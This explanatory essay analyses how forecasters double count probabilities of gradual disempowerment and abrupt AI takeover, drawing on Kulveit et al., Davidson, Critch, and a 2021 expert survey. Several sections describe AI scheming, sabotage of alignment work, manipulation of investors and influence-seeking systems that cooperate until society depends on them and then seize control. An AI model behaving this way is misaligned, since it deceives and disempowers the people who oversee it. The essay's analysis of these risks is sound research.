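# Double counting in probability estimates for gradual and sudden AI failure

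## How estimates of slow and sudden AI failure can overlap

Researchers who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence often describe two ways humanity could permanently lose control of its future. In an abrupt takeover, one or more AI systems rapidly seize power. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence through many small steps as AI systems take on more of the work and decisions that economies, cultures and governments depend on, without any AI system having to stage a coordinated seizure of power. Earlier literature focused mostly on the abrupt version. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the slow version under that name, and by October 2026 it had reached a general audience through reports such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

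Forecasters sometimes give separate probabilities to slow and sudden AI failure. For example, a forecaster might give 16% to a catastrophe that follows erosion (a weakening of human control that is not yet permanent) and 16% to an abrupt takeover. Adding the two gives 32%, but a takeover that comes after years of erosion fits both descriptions, so the sum includes it twice. Double counting means adding the probabilities of overlapping possibilities as if they excluded each other. The probability that at least one occurs could be anywhere from 16% to 32%, and the two estimates alone are not enough to determine it.

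### Credences, events and endpoints

Numbers of this kind are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that people who offer such figures are giving a gut feeling. That is a reason to doubt the figures' accuracy, but the rules of probability still apply to them. Someone who believes both 16% figures, however loosely, cannot consistently believe in a total of 10% or 40%.

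A probability applies to an event, meaning anything that either happens or does not. The word "risk" is looser, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates four uses of it: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Someone who calls erosion "a risk" may well mean that it is a cause of catastrophe, while someone who speaks of "a 16% risk of takeover" means a probability. Estimates can be added only if they are probabilities and it is clear which events they apply to.

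It also helps to distinguish the pathway from the endpoint. The endpoint is the final outcome that an estimate counts, such as extinction or permanent loss of human control, and the pathway is the series of events that leads to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one pathway to an existential outcome in which a hazard spreads, intervention fails, and a civilization-scale catastrophe follows. The pathway to permanent disempowerment can have fewer steps. Authority passes to AI systems and humans never regain it, perhaps because dependence accumulates without any decisive incident. In the same analysis, even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily cause extinction.

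Probability estimates with different endpoints can't meaningfully be added together. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. That is broader than extinction, so it would make no sense to add someone else's extinction estimate to Duvenaud's figure.

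In the running example, both figures concern the same outcome, permanent loss of human control. Let G be the event that humanity permanently loses control after a period of erosion, and T the event that it does so through an abrupt takeover. G is broader than gradual disempowerment, which by definition excludes a coordinated seizure of power by AI. G specifies what came before the final loss of control but not how that loss happened, so G and T can overlap.

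### The addition rule and its bounds

For any two events, the probability that at least one of them happens is

P(G or T) = P(G) + P(T) − P(G and T).

The first two terms both count the futures that contain both events, so the third subtracts those futures once. A partition divides the possibilities into cells of which exactly one must be true. Here the four cells are G without T, T without G, both, and neither, and their probabilities add to 100%. If each event has a probability of 16%, the cells' probabilities depend on the overlap as follows (all figures in percent).

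| Both G and T | G only | T only | Neither | Total (G or T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 68 | 32 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 72 | 28 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 76 | 24 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 16 |

The overlap cannot be smaller than zero, so the total cannot exceed the sum. Nor can the overlap be larger than either event, so the total cannot fall below the larger of the two numbers. In general,

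max(P(G), P(T)) ≤ P(G or T) ≤ min(1, P(G) + P(T)).

If the two probabilities add up to less than 100%, the width of this range equals the smaller one. So uncertainty about the overlap matters a lot when the two pathways are about equally likely, as they are here, but little when one is much less likely than the other.

One way to narrow the range is to assume that the events are independent, meaning that learning one had happened would not change the probability of the other. The overlap is then 0.16 × 0.16, or 2.56%, and the total is 29.44%. But there is little reason to assume independence, because both events involve very capable AI systems and institutions that failed to contain them, so evidence for one is likely to be evidence for the other. Independence is also different from mutual exclusion. If G and T exclude each other, learning that one has happened rules out the other, so they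 are not independent. A better approach is to ask the forecaster in what share of the futures with an abrupt takeover erosion came first. If the answer is half, the overlap is half of 16%, or 8%, and the total is 24%.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch gives about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, and dies out as a result. Critch brings the total to 85% by giving "an additional 50%" to a slower process after AGI arrives, in which automated industries come to sustain an economy that doesn't need people.

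A reader asked whether these scenarios were disjoint, and Critch replied by distinguishing three cases. The 35% covers extinction from a loss-of-control event, and the 50% covers extinction from the industrial process without such an event. Cases where a loss-of-control event leads to extinction through the industrial process are counted only in the 35%. Critch wrote that the word "additional" was supposed to convey this, since one does not generally add probabilities unless the events are disjoint.

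The sum is valid only because the 50% is the probability that humanity escapes the early loss of control and then succumbs to the slow process. Critch's figures leave a 65% chance of escaping, so the chance of slow extinction *given* that escape is 50 out of 65, or about 77%. Adding the 77% to the 35% would give 112%, and the impossible total would expose the mistake. The same mistake with two figures of 16% would give 32%, which is a possible total and so wouldn't reveal the error.

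### Four relations between erosion and takeover

The size of the overlap depends on how erosion and takeover are actually related, and partly on how the estimator defines the categories.

Slow and sudden failure may be mutually exclusive, in which case the overlap is zero and the total is the full 32%. This could be a fact about AI, if a takeover were possible only in the first months after some breakthrough, before institutions had time to weaken. It can also result from how cases are counted, as with Critch, who assigns the mixed case to one side by rule. Defining the two failures differently is not enough to make them exclusive. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) reserves "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power, and mentions another route to disempowerment, in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. These are different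 processes, but AI systems could still seize power in a world that has already become too complex to steer.

Erosion may also precede a takeover without contributing to it. Suppose people hand over more and more decisions for ten years, and an AI system then seizes power by a method that would have worked just as well in the first year. The case still falls under both G and T, because G depends only on what happened earlier. Here the overlap depends on how common erosion is by the time a takeover comes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually, with models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. If that is right, many of the takeovers in the forecaster's 16% probably have some erosion behind them, and if all of them do, the total drops to 16%. The overlap also depends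 heavily on how strict the test for erosion is. If any growth in reliance on AI counts, erosion will precede nearly every event of the coming decades, and "preceded by erosion" will hardly distinguish one catastrophe from another.

Gradual and sudden failure are more closely connected when erosion helps cause the takeover. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in much the same way. A future in which the trigger is an AI system's seizure of power belongs to both G and T, while one with a different trigger, such as a financial shock, belongs only to G.

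If erosion can cause a takeover, the two are more likely to occur together, but each can still happen without the other. Suppose the forecaster gives serious erosion a 40% chance, and expects a takeover in 30% of the futures with erosion and about 6.7% of the futures without it. Takeover after erosion then has a probability of 12% and takeover without erosion 4%, so T is 16%. If erosion ends in permanent loss of control without a takeover in another 4% of futures, G is also 16%. The overlap is 12% and the total is 20%. Someone who treated erosion and takeover as "really the same risk" would report 16%, leaving out the 4% of futures where control is permanently lost without a takeover. Someone who added the 40% for erosion to the 16% for takeover would get 56%, which mixes the probability of an intermediate stage with that of a final outcome.

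That 40% includes many futures in which people recover. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for modelling only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out political opposition, conflict and other social reactions that could redirect the process. If Jedlička is right, a high probability of erosion is compatible with a fairly low probability of G. Causation can also run in the opposite direction, as in Critch's mixed case, where the loss of control sets off the slow industrial process.

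Finally, there may be no clear line between slow and sudden failure. Jedlička expects that trajectories that begin gradually may branch, reverse or shift abruptly, so a single history could have slow and fast stretches. It is also unclear which stretch to time. Critch gives a 28% chance that developments before 2030 "seal our fate", with the last people dying before 2040. That could count as sudden, because the outcome became certain early, or as slow, because the dying could take years. A long decline may also pass its point of no return on a single day without anyone noticing.

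Suppose the forecaster sorts the futures by how long the loss of control took: 10% for less than a year, 6% for one to five years, and 10% for more than five, for a total of 26%. Drawing the line between sudden and gradual at one year gives 10% sudden and 16% gradual, while drawing it at five years gives 16% sudden and 10% gradual. The total is the same either way, and there may be no fact that makes one line correct. But if the two estimates use different lines, so that "gradual" means more than a year and "sudden" means less than five, each gets 16%, and their sum of 32% counts the middle 6% twice.

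The total probability of AI failure is clear only if forecasters clearly define which outcomes count as failure. Bales treats humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization as a matter of degree. People might survive in comfort with a say over some small part of what happens. Two forecasters who agree on every detail of such a future may still disagree on whether to count it, wherever they draw the line between slow and fast failure.

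### What depends on the total and on the split

The total probability of permanent loss of control affects how much caution is warranted. A policy that halves this probability but delays useful technology would reduce the risk by eight percentage points if the total is 16%, and by sixteen if it is 32%. The larger reduction may justify the delay even if the smaller one does not. An error in estimating the overlap can therefore change the decision even when the estimates for both pathways are reasonable.

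The split between the two pathways affects where effort should go, because they call for different remedies. Critch looks mainly to regulation that forbids uncontrolled, fully automated AI research to prevent early loss of control. The main hope for stopping the slow process is worldwide coordination to preserve industries that serve people, such as healthcare and agriculture. Critch thinks that making AI systems obedient would greatly reduce the first danger but not address the second, because some of the people the systems obey would accept human extinction. Critch also considers how many people already work on each problem, and spends most of the week on the slower one partly because it gets less attention.

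Futures that contain both erosion and takeover make it harder to estimate how much preventing takeovers would reduce the total risk. Suppose the total is 24%, the chance of takeover is 16%, and the chance of both takeover and erosion is 8%. A programme that stopped every takeover would remove 16 points only if humanity recovered from the erosion in the mixed futures. If the erosion led to the same endpoint without a takeover, the programme would remove 8 points, and the other 8 would remain as gradual disempowerment.

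## The 2025 gradual disempowerment paper and the dispute over whether it names a new risk

Kulveit and colleagues released their paper in January 2025, and a version appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper treats slow failure as a risk in its own right. Critics reply that forecasters had already counted most of these futures, either under misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from what people intend) or under power concentration, in which a few people end up with nearly all the power. The dispute matters to anyone adding up probabilities, because the total should rise only if the risk is new.

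### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests today. People have explicit ways to control these systems, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human participation to function. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, even if its rulers care little about them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

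AI weakens both protections. Once AI systems do most of the work and much of the thinking, a company or government can neglect people without becoming less effective. AI systems may also pursue their assigned goals more ruthlessly than human staff would. If they do, goals that were already poor stand-ins for human welfare, such as a media company's goal of holding people's attention, do more harm.

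80,000 Hours, in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*, describes how this might unfold without any AI system having to deceive anyone or disobey an instruction. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and its competitors follow. Politicians use AI advisers to win elections. The early adopters see this as success. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. Officials find they no longer understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them.

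When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in the others. Economic power shapes political decisions and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. People who lose their wages could vote for redistribution, but that only helps if the state still answers to voters. They could demand that it answer to them, but that takes a culture in which people still value human control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

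"Gradual Disempowerment" contrasts all this with abrupt takeover, but earlier work had mixed the two. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that describes both a "slow-rolling catastrophe" and influence-seeking patterns in AI systems that could cause "sudden breakdowns". They find a closer match in a category that Critch and Stuart Russell proposed in 2023, where competition drives institutions to hand control to AI step by step, leading to the slow industrial process that Critch describes. They also quote Critch's "additional 50%" for gradual loss of control, but give no probability of their own.

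Contrasting gradual disempowerment with takeover does not show how often one leads to the other. In the online discussion of the paper, a co-author agreed that it had not developed this relationship. The co-author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it seemed likely to increase takeover risk, much as races between AI developers do.

If that is right, part of the risk belongs in the takeover estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 10% chance if institutions stay strong and a 20% chance if they weaken, and thinks the two conditions equally likely. The overall chance of takeover is then 15%. Someone who had assumed strong institutions should raise their takeover estimate from 10% to 15%. Adding the extra five points to the gradual disempowerment estimate too would count them twice.

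### Davidson's critique and the replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson calls gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration, but doubts that it is an important, distinct risk. Davidson, who has also studied how AI could help a small group seize power, bases most of the critique on the difference between most people losing power and everyone losing it.

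In the economy, Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to make more systems, and governments could tax anything above that. The likely result is extreme inequality among humans, with the owners of capital still in charge.

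Kulveit replied that this relies heavily on the state. Property rights and taxes work only as long as the state enforces them, and people may have little say over money that an institution collects in their name. Britain's tax authority, for example, is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king no longer decides how the revenue is spent. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. A third objected that such barriers would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and so would favour the humans with access, which would again be power concentration.

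The two sides also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to control what gets produced by choosing what to consume. Kulveit answers that culture forms people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it can change what consumers want.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the people at the top would lose power. Davidson asks how this could happen to the heads of the leading states and AI companies if alignment is solved, since there would be only a few dozen of them, with truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them and good reasons to cooperate. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large institutions, where the person nominally in charge is often more of a servant. AI systems aligned to the institution could leave such a person rubber-stamping decisions. If the systems instead answered to one person, such as a president, that would be a personal dictatorship.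 Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain to stay rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI systems would take over. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest to do the same.

Davidson does find one version of the threat distinct, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and competition makes people rely on them anyway. Davidson describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. People hand more and more to systems that give them an edge over other humans but divert over 99% of the resources to worthless ends. Ideologies develop to justify this. The blocs can't agree to stop because no bloc's AI can verify that another's will keep a promise.

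Davidson considers this coherent but unlikely on such a scale, partly because moderate misalignment may not last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they are honest enough to make progress, misalignment shrinks. If they are sabotaging the work, the danger is the familiar one of power-seeking AI. On this argument, most of the probability assigned to the distinctive case shifts partly to safety and partly to takeover.

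In the remaining case, alignment is solved and all humans still lose power. Davidson guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He is comparing overall probabilities, so the figure for this case depends partly on how likely alignment is to be solved. If that figure were 2% and the chance of solving alignment were 50%, the risk *given* solved alignment would be 4%.

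Other readers had similar doubts. One was sceptical that the scenario is plausible if developers can align each system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Another listed three conditions that would make it unlikely: AI systems that don't lie egregiously, no strong legal rights for AI before it is fully aligned, and no global war. This critic argued that losing any of them would be catastrophic in far more scenarios than those in the paper. A co-author replied that, if no takeover came first, serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions failing completely.

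Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for a system that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Kulveit says gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on misalignment in that sense. It would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant that AI carries out what humanity would want on reflection. A coauthor considers current systems already misaligned, and expects safe systems to perform so much worse that competitors won't use them even after learning how to build them. The systems in use would then be misaligned even though alignment had been solved as a research problem.

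The replies also show how hard it is to tell a gradual loss of power from a sudden one. Kulveit and Duvenaud both cite Europe's monarchs, who went from absolute rule to ceremonial roles. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that this history was violent. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and Britain's later kings gave up their remaining powers aware of such examples. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others. A historian who looked only at the countries that surrendered would call the process gradual.

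### Three questions and eight cases

Three yes-or-no questions separate most of these positions. Are the AI systems in use misaligned, meaning they fail to do what their developers or users want? Do they seek power, for themselves or on someone's orders? Do some humans keep power? The table applies these questions only to futures in which most people have permanently lost influence. Neither side has filled in such a table, so the entries are inferred from their definitions and arguments. The percentages in the last column are invented for illustration, and the remaining 62% covers futures in which most people keep their influence.

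| Misaligned? | Seek power? | Some humans keep power? | Gradual disempowerment for Kulveit and colleagues? | For Davidson? | Existing category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Only without a coordinated seizure | No | AI takeover | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partial takeover, power concentration | 2% |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, but not takeover | 4% |
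| Yes | No | Yes | No | Only as a mechanism | Misalignment, power concentration | 2% |
| No | Yes | No | Only without a coordinated seizure | No | Takeover, if that includes aligned AI | 1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Power concentration, including coups | 6% |
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes, but much less likely | None | 1% |
| No | No | Yes | No | Only as a mechanism | Power concentration | 10% |

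One of the paper's authors worries that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI and hand power to it, even if they knew how to build something safer. This is why the combination of aligned systems that seek power and no humans who keep it is included, though it may look contradictory.

The two sides mostly agree on which cases are gradual disempowerment. Both include the two cases in which AI systems don't seek power and no human keeps it, which total 5% in the example. They differ over cases in which AI systems each grab a little power without coordinating. These fit the paper's description, but Davidson thinks people who worry about AI risk would already accept them as part of their concern. Davidson also finds the paper's mechanisms most convincing when a small elite keeps its power and everyone else loses theirs through markets, politics and culture, without anyone staging a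 coup. Forecasters may already have counted that outcome, even though the mechanism is new.

How much gradual disempowerment adds therefore depends on the forecaster's earlier list. Suppose the list covered only seizures of power, whether by AI systems or by people using them. In the example these are the four power-seeking cases, which total 21%. The other four add 17 points, and the total rises to 38%. This is an expansion, meaning that it adds possibilities no earlier category covered. (If the list also had an "other" category, some of the 17 points may already have been in it.)

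Suppose instead that the list had two broader categories, catastrophes from misalignment and extreme power concentration, at 20% each. Two of the cases, with a combined probability of 4%, belong to both categories, so the list covers 36%. Gradual disempowerment then adds at most two percentage points, for the cases in which the systems are aligned and no human keeps power. That is a tenth of either category, which matches Davidson's guess. Describing the slow routes inside the old categories in more detail is a refinement, which splits a possibility the forecaster had already counted without changing its probability.

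These two forecasters can agree about every possible future and still disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a new risk, because the first has found 17 missing percentage points and the second has found two.

Neither total measures the probability of permanent loss of human control, because half the cases leave some humans in power. In the example, the cases in which no human keeps power total 18%, of which 13 percentage points involve power-seeking AI and 5 do not. Adding these two figures doesn't double count anything, because no case can be in both groups.

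### What the published numbers can support

The online discussion of the paper includes one of the few estimates that give probabilities for both gradual and sudden failure. A commenter gave about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. They gave 20% to scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals, and 10% to direct takeover after safety measures.

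The three figures do not add up to a 70% risk, because scheming is a step on the way to takeover. The commenter's 10% for takeover is what remains of the 20% for scheming after safety measures have stopped some of the schemers. The total risk is therefore 50% if takeover never overlaps with the 40% for gradual disempowerment or power concentration, and 40% if every takeover also counts as one of those outcomes.

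That 40% to 50% is the chance of a broad set of bad outcomes. The chance of permanent loss of human control could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. If a small elite rules in all the futures that make up the commenter's 40%, only the 10% for takeover counts. If an elite rules in none of them, the total could be as high as 50%, depending on how many of the takeovers are already included in the 40%. The missing number is the share of the 40% in which no human keeps power. Suppose it were a quarter, which is 10% of all futures, and those futures already included half of the takeovers. Adding the other half, which is 5%, would make the chance of losing human control 15%.

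The same exchange includes a smaller ambiguity of this kind. The critic with the three conditions guessed 20% for scheming and 10% for egregious lying "even absent scheming", and the commenter added these to get about 30%. That is correct if the 10% is the chance that lying occurs and scheming does not. If it is the chance of lying given no scheming, it applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, and the total is 28%. The difference is small here because both numbers are small.

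Duvenaud's figure can't be split between acute and gradual disempowerment. When Wiblin asked how the probability of doom divides between the two, Duvenaud gave only a total of 70–80%. Earlier in the interview, Duvenaud had described the most likely future as one in which humanity gets some way along gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment, or a much faster takeover comes first. If AI seizes power after the alignment failure in the first scenario, the case belongs to both pathways.

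Adding separate figures for the two pathways would count such cases twice. Subtracting another person's takeover estimate from Duvenaud's total would also be a mistake, because the result would mix two people's beliefs and leave out any erosion that came before a takeover.

The definition of doom affects this estimate even more than the overlap does. Duvenaud counts a future as doom if competition replaces humanity with more competitive beings, even fairly interesting ones. Wiblin asked what the figure would be if such a future counted as good, and Duvenaud answered 5% or 10%, mainly because a single stable power might lock in the wrong values. Changing the definition lowers the estimate by at least 60 percentage points without changing any belief about what will happen.

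In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if alignment is solved. Its probability can be added to that of earlier catastrophes if, like Critch's 50%, it is the probability that humanity both avoids those catastrophes and is later gradually disempowered.

80,000 Hours gives no probability. In its profile, it says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and that they are difficult to disentangle from the risks of power-seeking AI. It also notes that some apparent disempowerment could be close to a utopia, where benevolent AI systems run society and people flourish. A forecaster would have to decide whether to count such a future before giving a probability.

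Better measurement may help with part of this. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud mentioned that Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called the underlying claims vague and very hard to turn into measurable questions. Such an index would track changes in human influence, so forecasts of it would mostly be about the erosion of that influence. To estimate the chance that people lose control permanently, a forecaster would still need the probability that they never regain it.

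### Whether resistance lowers the total

In August 2026, Jedlička criticised both Kulveit's paper and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, arguing that people would fight back long before they lost all influence. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for limits on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces may be highly skilled and well placed to organise. Jedlička expects them to face an opposing bloc of people whose income depends on AI, so that disempowerment would come through open conflict, and perhaps revolt.

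Jedlička also doubts that the process would unfold the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. The paper describes disempowerment that is global and permanent, so the process would have to succeed in all of them. With three blocs, each with an independent 50% chance of succumbing, the chance that all three did would be 12.5%. But the blocs are not independent. Duvenaud argues that governments that preserve civil liberties may fall behind those that restrict them. If so, a loss of human influence in one bloc would make it more likely in the others.

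Duvenaud also expects unrest, but draws the opposite conclusion. In the interview with Wiblin, he imagined 30% or 40% of people having plenty of free time and AI tools to help them protest. He said a state that allowed this would collapse, so governments would crack down, and they could do so because they no longer needed people to work. According to Jedlička, "Gradual Disempowerment" assumes that an AI-enhanced security apparatus could hold off a revolution. Jedlička also allows for this outcome, since a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or settle a society's path permanently.

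So resistance could make the smooth version of gradual disempowerment much less likely without reducing the total risk by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster gives gradual disempowerment 16%, assuming that people stay passive, and then decides that serious resistance would arise in half of those futures. Of the eight percentage points affected, perhaps four go to futures where humanity recovers, two to futures where governments crush the revolt and human influence disappears anyway, and two to futures where a power-seeking AI system uses the conflict to seize control. Gradual disempowerment, including the crushed revolts, falls from 16% to 10%, but the probability of takeover rises by two points, so the total risk falls by only four.

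Jedlička gives no probabilities and says the argument does not rule out takeover attempts, which could happen whatever the public does. The objection is therefore strongest against the slow route in which society never pushes back. A forecaster who accepts it still has to estimate how often society would recover if it did resist.

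## The 2021 survey of AI risk scenarios and its "other" category

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported the answers of 75 people who worked on AI safety and governance, out of 135 contacted in August 2020. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate the release of ChatGPT by more than two years. But they show how a group of specialists divided AI catastrophe into scenarios years before Kulveit and colleagues wrote about one of today's main pathways under its present name, gradual disempowerment.

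### What the researchers estimated

Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had happened. A sixth option, "other", was a catch-all for every possibility not listed. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities. Someone who gave war 10% thought that war would account for a tenth of AI catastrophes, but could still believe that such a catastrophe was very unlikely.

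| Scenario | Description | Cases it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value | None stated |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence | None stated |
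| Slow scenario | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence | Cases where superintelligence or influence-seeking AI also occurs |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI | None stated |
| Misuse | One or more actors cause a catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI | Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI |

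The median answer for each of these scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15–18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The middle half of the answers for superintelligence ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their own estimates, with a median confidence rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). The medians may be similar partly because people tend to spread probability evenly over the options a questionnaire lists.

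The median estimates for different scenarios can't safely be added, even when the scenarios exclude each other. The medians for superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and the slow scenario sum to at most 37.5%, yet the median of respondents' totals for the three was 50%. For example, suppose three people give one scenario 0%, 60% and 10%, and give another 60%, 0% and 10%. Each scenario has a median of 10%, but the three people's totals are 60%, 60% and 20%, with a median of 60%. Means can be added, and here they are about 23.3% for each scenario and 46.7% for the total.

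The scenarios also overlapped to some extent. The exclusions in the table settle some cases. For instance, a slow decline that ends with influence-seeking systems taking control does not count under the slow scenario. But the descriptions don't clearly separate influence-seeking AI from war. Suppose two countries go to war over AI, their automated systems start to fail in a chain, and humans never regain control. The war description requires human actions to be the "proximate cause", and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether they were. Replying to a reader, the survey team acknowledged limitations, "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios", and advised people to treat the results only as signposts. Respondents had to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among the scenarios, so this overlap would distort the split without raising the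 total.

It was also unclear which events counted as AI catastrophes at all. The survey defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this could include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. The team had meant to include such wars but agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

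### Christiano's slow scenario

Two of the five scenarios came from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote as a forerunner of their own work. The half of the essay about slow failure starts with the difference between what is easy to measure and what people want. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because it can check which messages work, but it can't learn this way how to help that person judge whether the candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning can test enormous numbers of strategies against a measured result, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

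Christiano describes how this might affect institutions. Police forces that use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Companies that use AI to raise profits start manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own shares and try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

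People correct these problems for a while by choosing better measures and imposing restrictions. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, and systems that pursue measurable goals take over the work of correcting it too. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so well-informed observers can disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises the failure.

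Most elements of gradual disempowerment already appear here, including competitive pressure and the loss of influence in several areas at once. The investors with manipulative advisers resemble the rubber-stamping leaders in Kulveit's reply to Davidson.

The two ideas still don't cover exactly the same futures. Christiano attributes the slow scenario to a failure to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence even if developers solved that problem, and those futures would count as gradual disempowerment but not as Christiano's scenario. The survey's slow scenario is also broader than gradual disempowerment in one respect, because it required humanity to lose only "some influence" rather than lose control permanently. A respondent who gave it 12% may have been thinking partly of futures in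 which people still had a substantial say.

The sudden half of the essay also overlaps with gradual disempowerment. In it, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour gets them deployed. Once society depends on them too heavily to recover from their failure, they stop cooperating. Christiano expects this to happen during a crisis and to cause obvious destruction, but he also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. A reader today might call this version gradual disempowerment if the systems had not coordinated, though a respondent in 2020 would probably have put it under influence-seeking AI.

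### What respondents put under "other"

Many respondents used "other" for scenarios they already had in mind. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* draws on transcripts of all the descriptions that respondents gave for this option. These descriptions included the gradual erosion of values, institutions and human capabilities, fragile automated infrastructure, and bureaucracies run by AI without human oversight. So the survey's "other" category already included some of the probability that a forecaster might now give to gradual disempowerment.

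At least a few respondents used the "other" category for variations on superintelligence or on one of Christiano's two scenarios, so the 20% is not purely a probability of unfamiliar dangers. If a respondent's "other" was mainly a variant of the slow scenario, their probability of slow failure was higher than their answer for the slow scenario alone, and their probability of unfamiliar dangers was lower than their answer for "other".

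Martin sorted many of the erosion cases into a new category called "decay", in which society becomes more fragile without a single destructive war or takeover. The report rates decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe. These ratings are first impressions, but they suggest treating decay like erosion and counting only the permanent cases in a total for existential catastrophe.

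### Refinement and expansion

Philosophers use the term awareness growth for learning of a possibility one had not considered, and usually divide it into refinement and expansion. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates both with an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. A person expects tomorrow to be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If they realize that the air might also be humid or dry, that is a refinement, and a 20% chance of a cold, cloudy day should stay at 20%, now divided between humid and dry. If they instead realize that the day might be misty, and mist excludes the other four kinds of weather, that is an expansion. They can then give mist a positive probability only by lowering the probability of some of the old possibilities.

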